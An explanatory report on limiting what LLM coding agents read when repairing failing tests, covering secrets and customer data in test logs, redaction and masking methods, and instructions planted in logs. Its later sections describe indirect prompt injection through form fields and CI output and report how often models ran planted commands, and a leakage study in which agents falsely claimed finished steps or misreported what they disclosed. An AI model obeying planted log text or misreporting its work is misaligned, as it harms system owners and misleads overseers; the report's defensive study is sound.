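# Least-privilege context for LLM agents in software testing

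## How test output reaches an agent, and what least privilege means for it

Least-privilege context means giving an AI agent only the text its current task requires. An agent here is a large language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. A common task for such an agent is repairing code that fails its tests. The agent needs some evidence of what went wrong, but it often gets far more, because the easiest way to supply that evidence is to pass along everything the test run printed.

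The surplus can do harm because it may contain passwords, personal data, or text that a stranger wrote. It also adds to the bill, since providers charge by the token, the unit of text that models process (roughly a short word or part of one). It may also make the repair better or worse. All of these effects depend on how text gets into the context, which is everything the model receives in a single call.

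### Tests, logs and continuous integration

A test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result. In a service that handles card payments, a test might issue a refund of 10.00 euros and check that the customer's balance rises by exactly that amount. This check is called an assertion. If the balance rises by 9.99 euros, the assertion fails and so does the test. A project's test suite is all its tests together, and there can be thousands of them.

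The test log is the text the suite prints as it runs. It usually has a line or so for each test, plus whatever the code being tested prints, such as set-up messages, database connections, warnings, and copies of requests and replies. A failed test also produces a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when it failed, with the file and line of each. Developers write most log lines to help themselves find faults, and few developers write them with an outside reader in mind.

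Most teams run their test suites through continuous integration (CI), an automated system that builds and tests the code after every change and stores a log of each run. When a run fails, a developer or an agent can read the log to find out why.

In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, a payment service has a suite of 4,000 tests, and three of them fail. The full log of one run is 60,000 tokens long, or about 15 per test. A harness could instead produce a failure record for each failing test, a short structured report with the test's name, the assertion, the relevant lines of the stack trace and the location in the code. The three records total 1,500 tokens, a fortieth of the log.

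The full log also contains three things that nobody needs to fix a refund: the database password, which the setup code prints when it connects; a real customer's email address, which someone once copied into the test data; and a line that an outside user typed into a form and the service logged.

### The repair loop

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the input, runs the tool calls and keeps the history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. A repair of the payment service would go through the same steps.

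The developer types an instruction, such as "fix the failing tests". The harness adds it to a text that already contains the vendor's instructions, the definitions of the available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends it all to the model. In the example, this first prompt has 10,000 tokens. The model can reply with a final message to the user or with a request for a tool call. Here it requests a call to the shell, the tool that runs typed commands, with the command that starts the test suite. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again.

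Call 2 therefore includes the original 10,000 tokens and the 60,000-token log. The model requests a source file, and the harness appends its text. The model then requests an edit, and the harness makes it. At call 7 the model requests another run of the suite to check the edit, and the harness appends a second log. It appends a third after call 13. The loop ends at call 20, when the model sends a message with no tool request.

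| Part of the example | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Tests in the suite | 4,000, of which three fail |
| Full log of one run | 60,000 tokens |
| Failure records for one run | 1,500 tokens |
| First prompt | 10,000 tokens |
| Model calls | 20 |
| Suite output joins the history | after calls 1, 7 and 13 |
| Unneeded matter in the log | a database password, a customer's email address, one line from an outside user |

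These figures assume every run is the same size and leave out file reads and the model's replies, which would add text in a real session.

No ordinary step in the loop removes anything from the history. Bolin points out that each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. This is deliberate, because it lets the provider reuse its earlier processing of the unchanged part, a technique known as prompt caching. Tool output that stays in the history and is sent again with later calls is retained output. For example, the first log is still in the prompt at call 20.

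OpenAI's servers could store the history so that Codex would not have to resend it with every request. Codex does not use that option, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to support customers who want the provider to store nothing. This choice is reasonable, but in the payment example it means that the harness sends the first copy of the password nineteen times.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to one instruction and exhaust this window. Codex handles this with compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter version that preserves the gist once it passes a set length. Compaction addresses only length. A password in a log that fits within the limit doesn't trigger it, and by the time compaction does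 run, the harness has already sent the full text with several calls.

### Sources, roles and scopes

The prompt contains much more than the log. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined the harnesses of 12 widely used agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, to find what each loads and from where. Harnesses load memory files, which are notes that stay on disk between sessions, from both the user's home folder and the project. They also load descriptions of installed tools and of "skills", which are short instruction files for particular jobs. Finally, they gather details about their environment. Claude Code adds the state of the version-control system and the five most recent commit messages (the notes developers attach to their changes), while Gemini CLI adds a tree of file and folder names. Vendors typically do not document these environment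 details, so users may have little idea what was sent with their request.

Li and colleagues describe each source by its content, role and scope. The role is a label for how much authority the model should give the text. OpenAI uses five roles, which rank from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Anthropic and Google use four, with slightly different names. Vendors train their models to follow the higher role when instructions conflict, and to apply the same ranking when a low-role instruction is risky. Scope is where and for how long a source applies. A user-scope file enters the context in every project the user opens. Project-scope text applies in every session of one project, and session-scope text is gone once the agent stops.

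The test log ranks near the bottom by both measures because it arrives as tool output, with a low role and session scope. But Li and colleagues built working attacks that get an agent to copy such text into a file that has a higher role or lasts longer.

Giving test output a low-authority role, such as a tool message, offers some protection against unwanted instructions, but it doesn't hide the content. The model can read a database password in a tool message as easily as in a system message, and can repeat it in a code comment, a commit message or the arguments of its next command.

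An operating system can stop one program from reading another's memory, and a web browser restricts the page data that a script from another site can reach. Within an agent's context, by contrast, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) found in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that sandboxing is "unavailable or probabilistic at best". The tags that harnesses place around each piece of text don't isolate it, because, as Li and colleagues found, they are plain text that whoever wrote the enclosed piece can imitate. Training a model to disregard a passage, or to keep quiet about it, makes the model more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that correctly refuses access 99% of the time, and say that an attacker will work on the other 1%.

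That leaves the harness as the last point at which anyone can apply a firm rule, before the text goes in. Li and colleagues write one round of the loop as

C<sub>i+1</sub> = C<sub>i</sub> ∪ exec(T<sub>i</sub>; E)

where C<sub>i</sub> is the context at round i, T<sub>i</sub> is the set of tools the model has chosen, and exec(T<sub>i</sub>; E) is what those tools return when they run in the environment E. The next context is the present one plus the new output. They add that a harness may take in all of that output or only part of it, and in the payment example the difference is 60,000 tokens against 1,500.

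### Least privilege, from acting to reading

The rule for making that choice is least privilege, one of eight design principles for shared computers set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a program with few privileges can do only limited damage through an accident or error, and that if someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit.

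Saltzer (1973) credits the idea of least privilege to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, an informal working note on Multics, an early time-sharing system. Saltzer looked for violations in Multics and attributed most of them to short-term programming convenience, or to cases where no other principle guided the designers. Appending a whole test log to a prompt is also a violation made for convenience.

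Least privilege applies to what an agent may read as well as to actions such as changing files, contacting servers or spending money. Saltzer and Schroeder, writing about the principle in 1975, were concerned with controlling programs' access to stored information. They listed unauthorized release first among the kinds of security violation, and their own example of least privilege is the military rule of need-to-know. They also describe an airline's reservation agent, who can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, though the airline may not want him to print the full list of reservations. A software agent that can request the record of a named failing test but cannot print the full log would be in much the same position.

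*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) explicitly extends least privilege to information. It proposes creating a new, short-lived agent for each task, giving it only the information and privileges the task needs, and using a "data minimizer" to decide what it receives. Context scoping is a convenient name for applying least privilege to what the model reads, as distinct from what it may do.

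An agent can satisfy one half of least privilege and fail the other. Suppose the harness lets the payment agent write to only one folder and blocks its network access, but appends the full log. The password and the customer's address are still in the context, and they have still gone to whoever runs the model. Now suppose the agent starts with 1,500 tokens of failure records and an unrestricted shell. One command can print the log that the CI system saved, and another can print the environment variables, which often contain passwords. The harness adds both outputs to the context like any others. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Limiting the first prompt is of little use unless the limits also cover what the tools can return.

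Christodorescu and colleagues analysed 11 attacks on deployed agents. They class the leak of secrets from Devin, a coding agent, and an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, as violations of both least privilege and secure information flow.

Another of the 1975 principles, fail-safe defaults, helps decide what to send the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to start from no access and list what to permit, because a missing permission stalls the job and is soon noticed, whereas a missing prohibition leaves access open and may never be noticed in normal use. A failure record works as a list of permissions, since it contains only the named fields. A harness that sends the full log after removing anything that looks like a password relies on prohibitions. If a failure record lacks a necessary line, the agent can ask for it, but a harness that filters the log can send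 a password in an unfamiliar format without anyone noticing.

The hard part is deciding which permissions to grant. A conventional phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can set its permissions in advance. But a user gives an agent its task in a sentence, and Christodorescu and colleagues show that the permissions it needs can change from one request to the next. To comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where teams keep code and track faults, an agent only needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its context still contains untrusted text from the first task. Clearing the context would be secure, but it would remove history that may be useful.

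Test repair has the same difficulty, because nobody knows which three records matter until the suite has run, and the cause of a bad refund may lie in a currency module whose own tests all pass. Saltzer wrote in 1973 that he had not yet found a case where least privilege seriously conflicted with what the system was meant to do. Christodorescu and colleagues do see a conflict for agents between widening access to improve performance and restricting it as the principle requires. The strength of the case for context scoping depends a good deal on which view is closer to the truth for test output, and only experiments on actual repairs can settle that.

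### The matching risks in OWASP's 2026 list

Security teams often classify such problems using lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Its latest *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, published in August (OWASP, 2026), bases its rankings on thousands of real incidents and expert judgment. None of the ten categories is specifically about a model reading more than it needs. The closest is excessive agency, ranked third, which covers systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than necessary. That category mostly concerns what an agent can do, and the risks of excess reading are spread over several others.

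Sensitive information disclosure, second on the list, is the clearest match. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it occurs when a system that includes a language model exposes confidential or regulated data through an unauthorized channel. The password and the customer's address both qualify. Practitioners' ranking of this risk closely matches the incident record, which is not true of every entry. Prompt injection, which covers the outside user's line if it contains instructions, ranks first but would not make the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but it means the first-place ranking rests more on judgment than the second-place one does.

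Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. It covers applications that allow excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, and OWASP describes it largely as a risk from attackers. The previous edition's entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, includes a "denial of wallet" scenario, in which an attacker runs up charges on a service that bills by use. In the payment example, the excessive use happens without an attacker, because nobody configured the harness to do anything other than repeatedly send three full logs back to the model.

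Hidden context exposure, eighth in the ranking in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, applies less directly to test output. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, describes hidden context as material that a developer supplies to the model and does not intend users to see, such as system prompts, tool definitions and policy information. Its examples do not include test logs. A project memory file that explains how to run the payment tests and includes the database password the agent needs to run them would fit the description. OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will discover whatever is in the hidden context, and to keep credentials out of it. A team could apply the same advice, unchanged, to its test logs.

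## Secrets and personal data in tests and logs

In security work, a secret is a value that grants access to something, such as a password, a login token or an API key (a string that identifies a program to an online service). Personal data is information about an identifiable person. Test suites may handle both, because tests log in to databases and need customer records to work with. The test output doesn't need to include either, but one careless line of code can print them, and the harness then passes them to the agent with the rest of the output.

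### How sensitive values get into test output

Many programs receive their passwords through environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A set-up script that prints all of these variables for debugging prints the passwords too. Process listings can also expose passwords, though less visibly. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, describe an audit of agent session logs in which a debugging command printed the full command line of a running experiment. The command line included an API key as a fallback in case the environment variable was empty, and the harness added the printed line to the history like any other tool output.

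Secrets can also reach logs through stack traces. A connection string puts a database's address, user name and password on one line, and some programs repeat the whole string in the error message when a connection fails. Programmers on LSST, an astronomical survey, wrote a function to hide secrets in CI output, and LSST's *add_mask* gives backtraces (stack traces) as a main reason for it. Verbose HTTP logs record complete web requests, including the header that proves who sent the request. In the simplest login scheme, that header contains the user name and password in Base64, which anyone can decode.

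Personal data usually gets into tests through fixtures, the data that a test loads before it runs. Copying a few real customer records from the production database is quicker than inventing them and gives more realistic data. Some test suites also record a live service's replies and replay them in later runs, so any customer details or valid tokens in those replies stay in the recording. Snapshot tests compare a program's output with a saved copy and print any differences. If the saved copy contains personal data, that data can appear in the part of the log that the agent most needs to read.

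### Where copies of one password end up

In the payment example, each of the three logs contains this line:

```
db connect host=db.internal user=pay_test password=Refund#2026
```

By call 20, the harness has sent the provider 39 copies of the password (19 from the first log, 13 from the second and 7 from the third). How long the provider keeps them depends on the account. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps Claude Code data from businesses and consumers for 30 days, or for five years if a consumer lets it train models on their data. Some business customers can arrange for Anthropic to store nothing after it returns a response, although *Zero data retention* makes exceptions for legal obligations and combating misuse.

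A developer can extend these periods without thinking about it. The `/feedback` command sends the whole conversation to Anthropic, which keeps it for five years. If a user agrees to share a session after a satisfaction survey, Claude Code uploads the transcript, and Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. Before the upload, Claude Code removes text that matches known patterns for API keys and tokens but leaves the rest unchanged. `Refund#2026` doesn't look like an API key, so it would probably remain in the transcript.

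Claude Code also writes a transcript to the developer's disk. Anthropic warns that if a command prints a credential, the value is saved in this file as plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Any program running under the developer's account can normally read it. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, but not the agent's saved memory. If the agent has saved a note on how to connect to the test database, including the password, the note stays until someone deletes it, and the harness may load it into later sessions.

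Teams that run agents in their own pipelines often keep traces, which record every model call for later debugging. A password in a prompt can end up with the provider, in the application logs and in the trace store. According to *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), if a redactor is placed in front of the model, all three receive the same placeholders instead.

The agent can then pass the password on. After a repair, it may open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes, and add a comment quoting the log as evidence. It can also put the password in the code. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that sees an administrator's credentials while debugging and later includes them in production code. Deleting the line doesn't remove it from the version history or from other people's copies of the repository.

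Changing a leaked password makes every copy of it useless, but many teams don't do it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of leaked secrets that were valid in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026.

### The provider and other readers

Exposing data to the provider carries real risks, but it is a different problem from exposing it to everyone else because the customer has a contract with the provider. Xia and Park assume an "honest but curious" provider, which runs the model correctly but may keep what it receives. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same assumption and lists ways stored prompts might spread further. An insider might copy them, a court might demand them, or a model trained on them might repeat them.

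Other readers include colleagues, contractors, anyone who can see a public repository, and malware on a developer's machine. They may be able to do more harm with the password than the provider's staff can. If `db.internal` accepts connections only from inside the company's network, the provider's staff can do little with the password, but a contractor or an intruder on that network can log in. Exposing a customer's email address, by contrast, is harmful in itself, and data-protection law may apply even if nobody misuses the address.

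Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider keeps the password for almost no time, but the agreement does nothing to keep it out of the pull request. A scanner that checks commits may keep the password out of the repository, but by then the provider has already received it. Only measures applied before the text enters the context address exposure both to the provider and in the repository.

### Leaks with no attacker present

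The best evidence on accidental leaks comes from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), a joint study that the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes released in June 2026. It tested agents on 12 office and technical tasks with no attacker involved, including onboarding new employees, handling refunds and writing public help articles from internal records. Each institute designed six of the tasks and built its own test environment. Both institutes then ran all 12 tasks ten times with each of three large models, which the report doesn't name, for a total of 720 runs.

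The environments held far more data than the tasks required, as a real company's systems would. Another model played the user and judged each run against 5 to 15 specific criteria per task. Some criteria concerned correctness and others safe handling of data, such as whether an email contained an API key. If an agent never sent the email, the judge marked the criterion as not applicable, so an agent couldn't earn a good safety score by failing at the job. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

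Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. The agents met most individual criteria, including 80% to 100% of those on safety, but usually failed at least one. On the Singapore tasks, one model was fully safe in at least 98% of runs, while the other two were fully safe in only about half. On the Korean tasks, which involved more technical material, the same model was fully safe in only 53% to 60% of runs.

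One of the Korean tasks resembles test repair. The agent had to move CI configuration from a private repository to a public template, and the files contained deployment tokens, login keys, internal server addresses and monitoring keys. In the Korean institute's runs, two of the models met every correctness criterion and the third met 81.4% of them, but no model was fully safe in more than 10% of its runs.

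A single overlooked server address may have been enough to fail a run, so it doesn't follow that nine runs in ten published a working key. Baek and colleagues say that agents were generally good at recognising passwords and API keys, but did worse when the context was less clear. In one task, the agent had to pass a customer's technical problem to a colleague, and some agents included the customer's private access token in the internal email. On this evidence, an agent repairing the payment service is more likely to be careful with a value labelled `password` than with an email address in a fixture.

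Asking an agent whether it handled sensitive data carefully is not a reliable check. In some runs, agents claimed to have completed steps when the record showed no corresponding tool call. One agent revealed a customer's risk flags to the customer, then noted in its reasoning that it had not revealed them. In another run, an agent read only the titles of some issues whose full text contained sensitive data. The judge model rated this as safe handling, while the human reviewer marked it not applicable because the agent had never had to redact anything. The reviewer was right that the run didn't test the agent's judgement, but leaving the full text unread did prevent the agent from disclosing it.

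### Credentials in agent tools and commits

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured credential leaks into an agent's context. They studied skills, which are instructions that often come with scripts for the agent to run. They sampled 17,022 skills from a marketplace of about 170,000, searched their text and code for potential problems, and ran 3,156 suspicious ones in isolation. They supplied fake credentials with a unique marker for each skill so they could trace any leak to its source.

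Confirmed problems appeared in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. In 437 of these, the problems came from carelessness rather than malice, and those skills contained 1,371 separate faults. Of those faults, 73.5% consisted of printing or otherwise displaying sensitive values, mostly for debugging. One skill for Google Workspace printed both of its login tokens to the console. This would do limited harm on a developer's own screen, but the harness captures console output and puts it into the agent's context.

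A harness captures a test suite's output in the same way, so the same mechanism applies to test repair. Test suites differ from skills in who writes them and what they connect to, so their rate could be well above or below 3.1%.

GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits that listed Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

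The rate for Claude Code varied widely over the year, peaking in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, then falling to 13 by December, roughly level with human developers. For much of the year, its commits were also about twice as long as human ones, so each had more lines that could contain a secret. These counts don't show whether an agent copied a password from a log or a developer typed it in, so they are only weak evidence about leaks from test output.

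CI machines hold many secrets. GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 computers, 59% of which were CI machines. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same computer, including build outputs and tool caches. Removing a password from one log may therefore leave several other copies that an agent could find.

Nobody seems to have measured secret leakage by agents that read test logs in CI. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of the risks of AI-assisted coding, found no benchmarks for leakage under realistic development and CI conditions. It also notes that scanners examine stored files, whereas an agent can leak a secret through temporary output that is never saved in a form scanners can read. The case for keeping secrets out of test logs is based on a well-understood mechanism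 and on measurements of similar systems.

### Synthetic fixtures and quieter logs

The most reliable remedy is to keep sensitive data out of the tests. A synthetic fixture is a made-up record in the same format as a real one, such as a customer called Test Person with an example.com email address. It can appear in any log or transcript without harming anyone. Recorded replies and snapshots need synthetic data too, but replacing them doesn't remove the old versions from the repository's history.

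A team can't replace the database password with a fake value as it can with customer data, because the password has to work. It can instead create a temporary database for each test run, with a new password that opens nothing else. The password may still appear in the log, but it expires when the run ends. Teams could also borrow the method of Chen and colleagues and put a unique marker in each fake value. If the marker later turns up in a pull request or a trace store, the team has found a leak that exposed only a fake value.

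Synthetic data can fail to reproduce a fault. Suppose the refund is a cent short only for customers who paid in two instalments in different currencies. A developer who invents a customer with one payment will see the test pass. The solution is to work out which feature of the real record triggers the fault and include it in the synthetic one, but this takes time and requires someone to look at the real record.

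Logging fewer sensitive values reduces the exposure that remains once tests use fixtures. In the payment service, a small edit to the set-up code would make it print the host and the user but not the password. A script can report which environment variables exist without giving their values. Automatic checks can help find lines that log secrets, and the one Chen and colleagues built looks for credential-like values passed to a print or logging command. However, editing a project's own log lines doesn't change the error messages from third-party libraries or stop an agent from printing the environment variables itself.

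Logging less also makes test failures harder to diagnose. If a test fails once in 200 runs, the full record of the web request may be the only clue, and developers who have removed it must wait for the next failure. Developers can instead keep the detailed log somewhere with restricted access and give the agent a shorter one.

### Scanners and CI masking

A scanner searches text for sensitive values and removes or reports them. Pattern scanners look for a known format. Amazon's access keys, for example, begin with recognisable letters. Entropy scanners look for strings that seem random, using Shannon's formula

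H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the string's characters that are character i. The result is in bits per character, and a higher number means a more varied string. `Refund#2026` has 11 characters, of which only the 2 repeats, and scores about 3.3. The 40-character identifiers that version control gives to commits typically score about 3.7. A threshold low enough to catch this password would therefore also flag most of the commit identifiers in the log, and removing those could cost the agent useful evidence.

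Scanners can do better by looking at the surrounding words, such as `password=`. GitGuardian uses this kind of context alongside entropy in its generic detectors, which found nearly 45% of the secrets it counted in 2025. A scanner that checks only for the formats of particular services would have missed most of those.

Agyemang and colleagues tested detection of sensitive values on 1,300 synthetic prompts. Pattern matching alone caught every email address, Amazon key and bearer token (a common kind of login token), but missed all the passwords, personal names and postal addresses. It missed all or part of 52% of the sensitive values in configuration files full of secrets, and 90% of those in a set of code and log excerpts. Adding a small language tool that recognises names reduced these rates to 32% and 59%.

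In the payment example, the pattern scanner tested by Agyemang and colleagues would probably remove the customer's email address but leave the password. The scanner failed partly because its rules were general-purpose. When the researchers added one rule for the format of a company's employee numbers, the leak rate for those numbers fell from 79.8% to zero. A team that knows how its own set-up code prints passwords can write an equally specific rule.

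CI masking works from a list of known values. According to GitHub's *About secrets*, GitHub's CI service removes from the logs any secret that a team has stored with it. GitHub's *Secrets reference* lists some other types that the service recognises and removes, including database connection strings. The line in the payment example is not in the usual form of a connection string, so the team would be safer not to rely on the service recognising it.

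For other values, a script has to register each one with the `add-mask` command. Powell (2022), in *Working with add-mask and GitHub Actions*, explains that the command hides a value only in output printed after the command runs. If the set-up code prints a password before registering it, the earlier line remains readable.

Masking also fails when the text changes. In Base64, `Refund#2026` becomes `UmVmdW5kIzIwMjY=`, which doesn't match the stored password although anyone can convert it back. A user of the deployment tool Octopus reported in *Filtered Sensitive Variables not masked in logs* that the tool hid the plain value but printed the Base64 version. Datadog, a monitoring company, warns that when a team stores several secrets as one block of structured data, GitHub's masking doesn't recognise a single secret extracted from it.

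CI masking applies only to the CI system's log, so an agent that runs the tests through its own shell tool gets the program's output unmasked. Masking can also damage harmless text. If the test database's password were `refund`, the CI system would blank out that word throughout the log, including in the names of failing tests.

### Placeholders and substitute values

A harness can apply its own redaction just before each model call, which covers CI logs and direct shell output alike. The simplest version replaces every sensitive value with the same mark. A typed placeholder also says what kind of value was there and gives it a number, so that the model can tell when two lines refer to the same thing. The harness keeps a private table of the real values and can put them back when the model requests a command that needs them. The end of the log line could look like this:

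| Treatment | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| None | `password=Refund#2026` |
| Plain mask | `password=***` |
| Typed placeholder | `password=[DB_PASSWORD_1]` |
| Substitute in the same format | `password=Kwtoxe47318` |
| Secret reference | `password=secret:payments-test/db` |

Xia and Park tested several of these methods on 200 synthetic agent sessions in which they had planted 852 credentials. Typed placeholders leaked 23.5% of the credentials. These were the 200 that appeared in pieces, for example with `Refund#` on one line and `2026` on another, so that no single piece matched a rule. Their system, SlotGuard, keeps a record of protected values through the session and links later fragments to them. It leaked none of the 852, but Xia and Park planted these values themselves and warn that it may miss others in real use.

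They also measured how redaction affects the agent's work. On 200 synthetic tasks, four models succeeded 93.5% to 100% of the time with the original text. Replacing sensitive values and file paths with generic marks reduced the success rate to 2.5% for every model, and typed placeholders raised it only to 20.5% to 38.5%. SlotGuard replaces secrets with invented values in the same format and keeps the harmless parts of a file path, such as the file type, so that the model can still write a sensible command. With SlotGuard, the models succeeded 89.5% to 100% of the time.

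The 2.5% is alarming, but these tasks seem to have depended heavily on the paths and credentials that the redaction hid. To repair the refund, the agent needs to know which file to edit, but it doesn't need the password. A team could redact the password completely, leave ordinary project paths alone, and probably lose very little performance. Agyemang and colleagues found that redaction also hurt answers to general prompts. A judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt over the answer to the redacted one 75% to 80% of the time, though they used small models and at most 50 prompts in each comparison.

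Any method that hides a value will also hide a bug that depends on it. Suppose a developer changes the set-up code to put the database login into a URL, and the tests can no longer connect. In a URL, # starts a separate section, so the program cuts the password off after `Refund`. An agent that sees `[DB_PASSWORD_1]` cannot notice this. The substitute in the table is worse, because it contains no # and looks like a password that should work. The agent may then make many calls looking for the fault elsewhere.

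### References that a tool resolves

With a secret reference, the model gets only the name of a secret, and a separate tool looks up the value and uses it. The value never has to appear in the text that the harness assembles, so no scanner has to catch it there. Anthropic does something similar when it runs Claude Code on its own servers. A proxy (a program that passes requests between two others) handles the GitHub login, and the credentials never enter the isolated machine where the agent works.

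This protection fails if the agent can get the value another way. The payment service's tests need the password to run. If they run on the agent's machine and read it from an environment variable, the agent can print that variable. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) treats credentials readable by an agent and the programs it starts as a distinct class of failure. To avoid it, the team can have a separate service hold the password, run the tests and return the results. The team still needs to check those results, because an error message can include the password after the tool has looked it up.

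References don't protect the customer's email address, which is test data rather than a credential. They also don't limit what the agent does with its access. If the agent can run any database query through the tool, it can read the customer table without seeing the password, and instructions planted in a log might cause it to do so.

Many existing tools aren't built this way. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside services. The analysis found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. The open research directions listed in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* include systems in which agents never hold long-lived secrets.

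A tool that holds the password could also help with the connection bug. The agent could use it to check whether the password contains any characters with a special meaning in web addresses, and the tool could return yes or no. The result reveals a little about the password, but it is enough for the agent to add the missing encoding step to the set-up code.

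## Instructions planted in logs and test output

Some text in a log may come from an attacker trying to control the agent. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in data a model will later read, such as a web page, a document or an error message. The attacker only needs a way to get text into something the agent reads, not access to the model or the company's systems.

### How a form entry becomes advice

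Programs often quote the input that caused an error, because developers need to see it to find the fault. If a customer types a word into the payment service's amount field, the service logs an error that includes the word. Anyone who can open the form can therefore write part of the log. An attacker can enter text that triggers an error and also reads like advice on fixing it, such as a note that the approved fix is to run a particular command. A developer would probably be suspicious of advice in the amount field, but a model that has to find and fix the fault sees the advice inside a plausible error report and may treat it as part of the diagnosis.

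Test logs are usually less exposed to public input than the logs of a live service, but outside text can still reach them through recorded requests and responses, or through messages that third-party packages print during a build. In an open-source project, an outside contributor can propose a new test and choose its name and failure message.

### How often models follow planted advice

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this attack on eight models in April 2026. Its test set has 42 texts, of which 32 contain an attack and 10 are harmless, for comparison. Shah placed them in five kinds of record from Amazon's cloud service, including application logs, error reports and CI build output. Some attacks used blunt phrases typical of prompt injection, while others imitated a company's repair instructions, with made-up procedure numbers. The planted commands would have widened the attacker's access,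 copied data out, changed settings or run a program from the internet.

Each model acted as a debugging assistant with tools for reading the records and running commands. When a model issued a dangerous command, the harness blocked it and ended the session. Each model faced every attack five times, for a total of 160 trials per model. Shah counted how often the first dangerous command was an exact copy of the planted one, and how often the model issued any dangerous command at all. The main prompt let the assistant investigate and fix problems. Another version added an instruction to report the findings and not execute any fixes.

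| Model | Copied the planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless records | Copied the planted command when told not to execute fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
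| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command. When an attack fails in all n trials, Shah's method puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at

1 − 0.025<sup>1/n</sup>

which is 2.3% for 160 trials. That treats the trials as independent, but they were 32 attacks repeated five times, so the result is less certain for attacks outside the set. Sonnet 4.6 also issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the trials with harmless records, so the planted text evidently had some influence on it. The same comparison comes out differently for Claude Opus 4.6, which issued dangerous commands slightly more often when there was no attack.

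Llama 3.3 issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless records. Some of those records described completed repairs, and a model that repeats old repairs can do damage without any attacker.

The disguised attacks were harder to resist. GPT-4o refused one blunt attack in all five trials but followed one that included a made-up procedure number in all five. Devstral 2 justified running a planted command by stating that "The resolution is documented in the logs". Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed one planted command was suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but still issued the rest of the command. Shah reports the rates by model, not by type of log, so they don't show whether CI build output is more or less dangerous than other logs.

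Planted text can also do harm when the model has no tools. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026), Pandey and Bhujang studied assistants that read security logs for human analysts. They generated 200 log entries for each experiment, 120 of which recorded an intrusion attempt, and planted text in a field that the intruder would control. The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The attack succeeded if the model labelled the intrusion harmless, left it out or played it down, or advised doing nothing.

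The average success rate was 26.6% without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence, which labelled the log fields as untrusted data and restricted the model to a few fixed answers. These averages include two kinds of planted text that rarely or never worked, blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions and text made to look encoded. The other two kinds were false claims of authority and imitations of the log's own structure. Their average success rate, calculated from the published figures, was about 51% without defences and 24% with the strongest defence.

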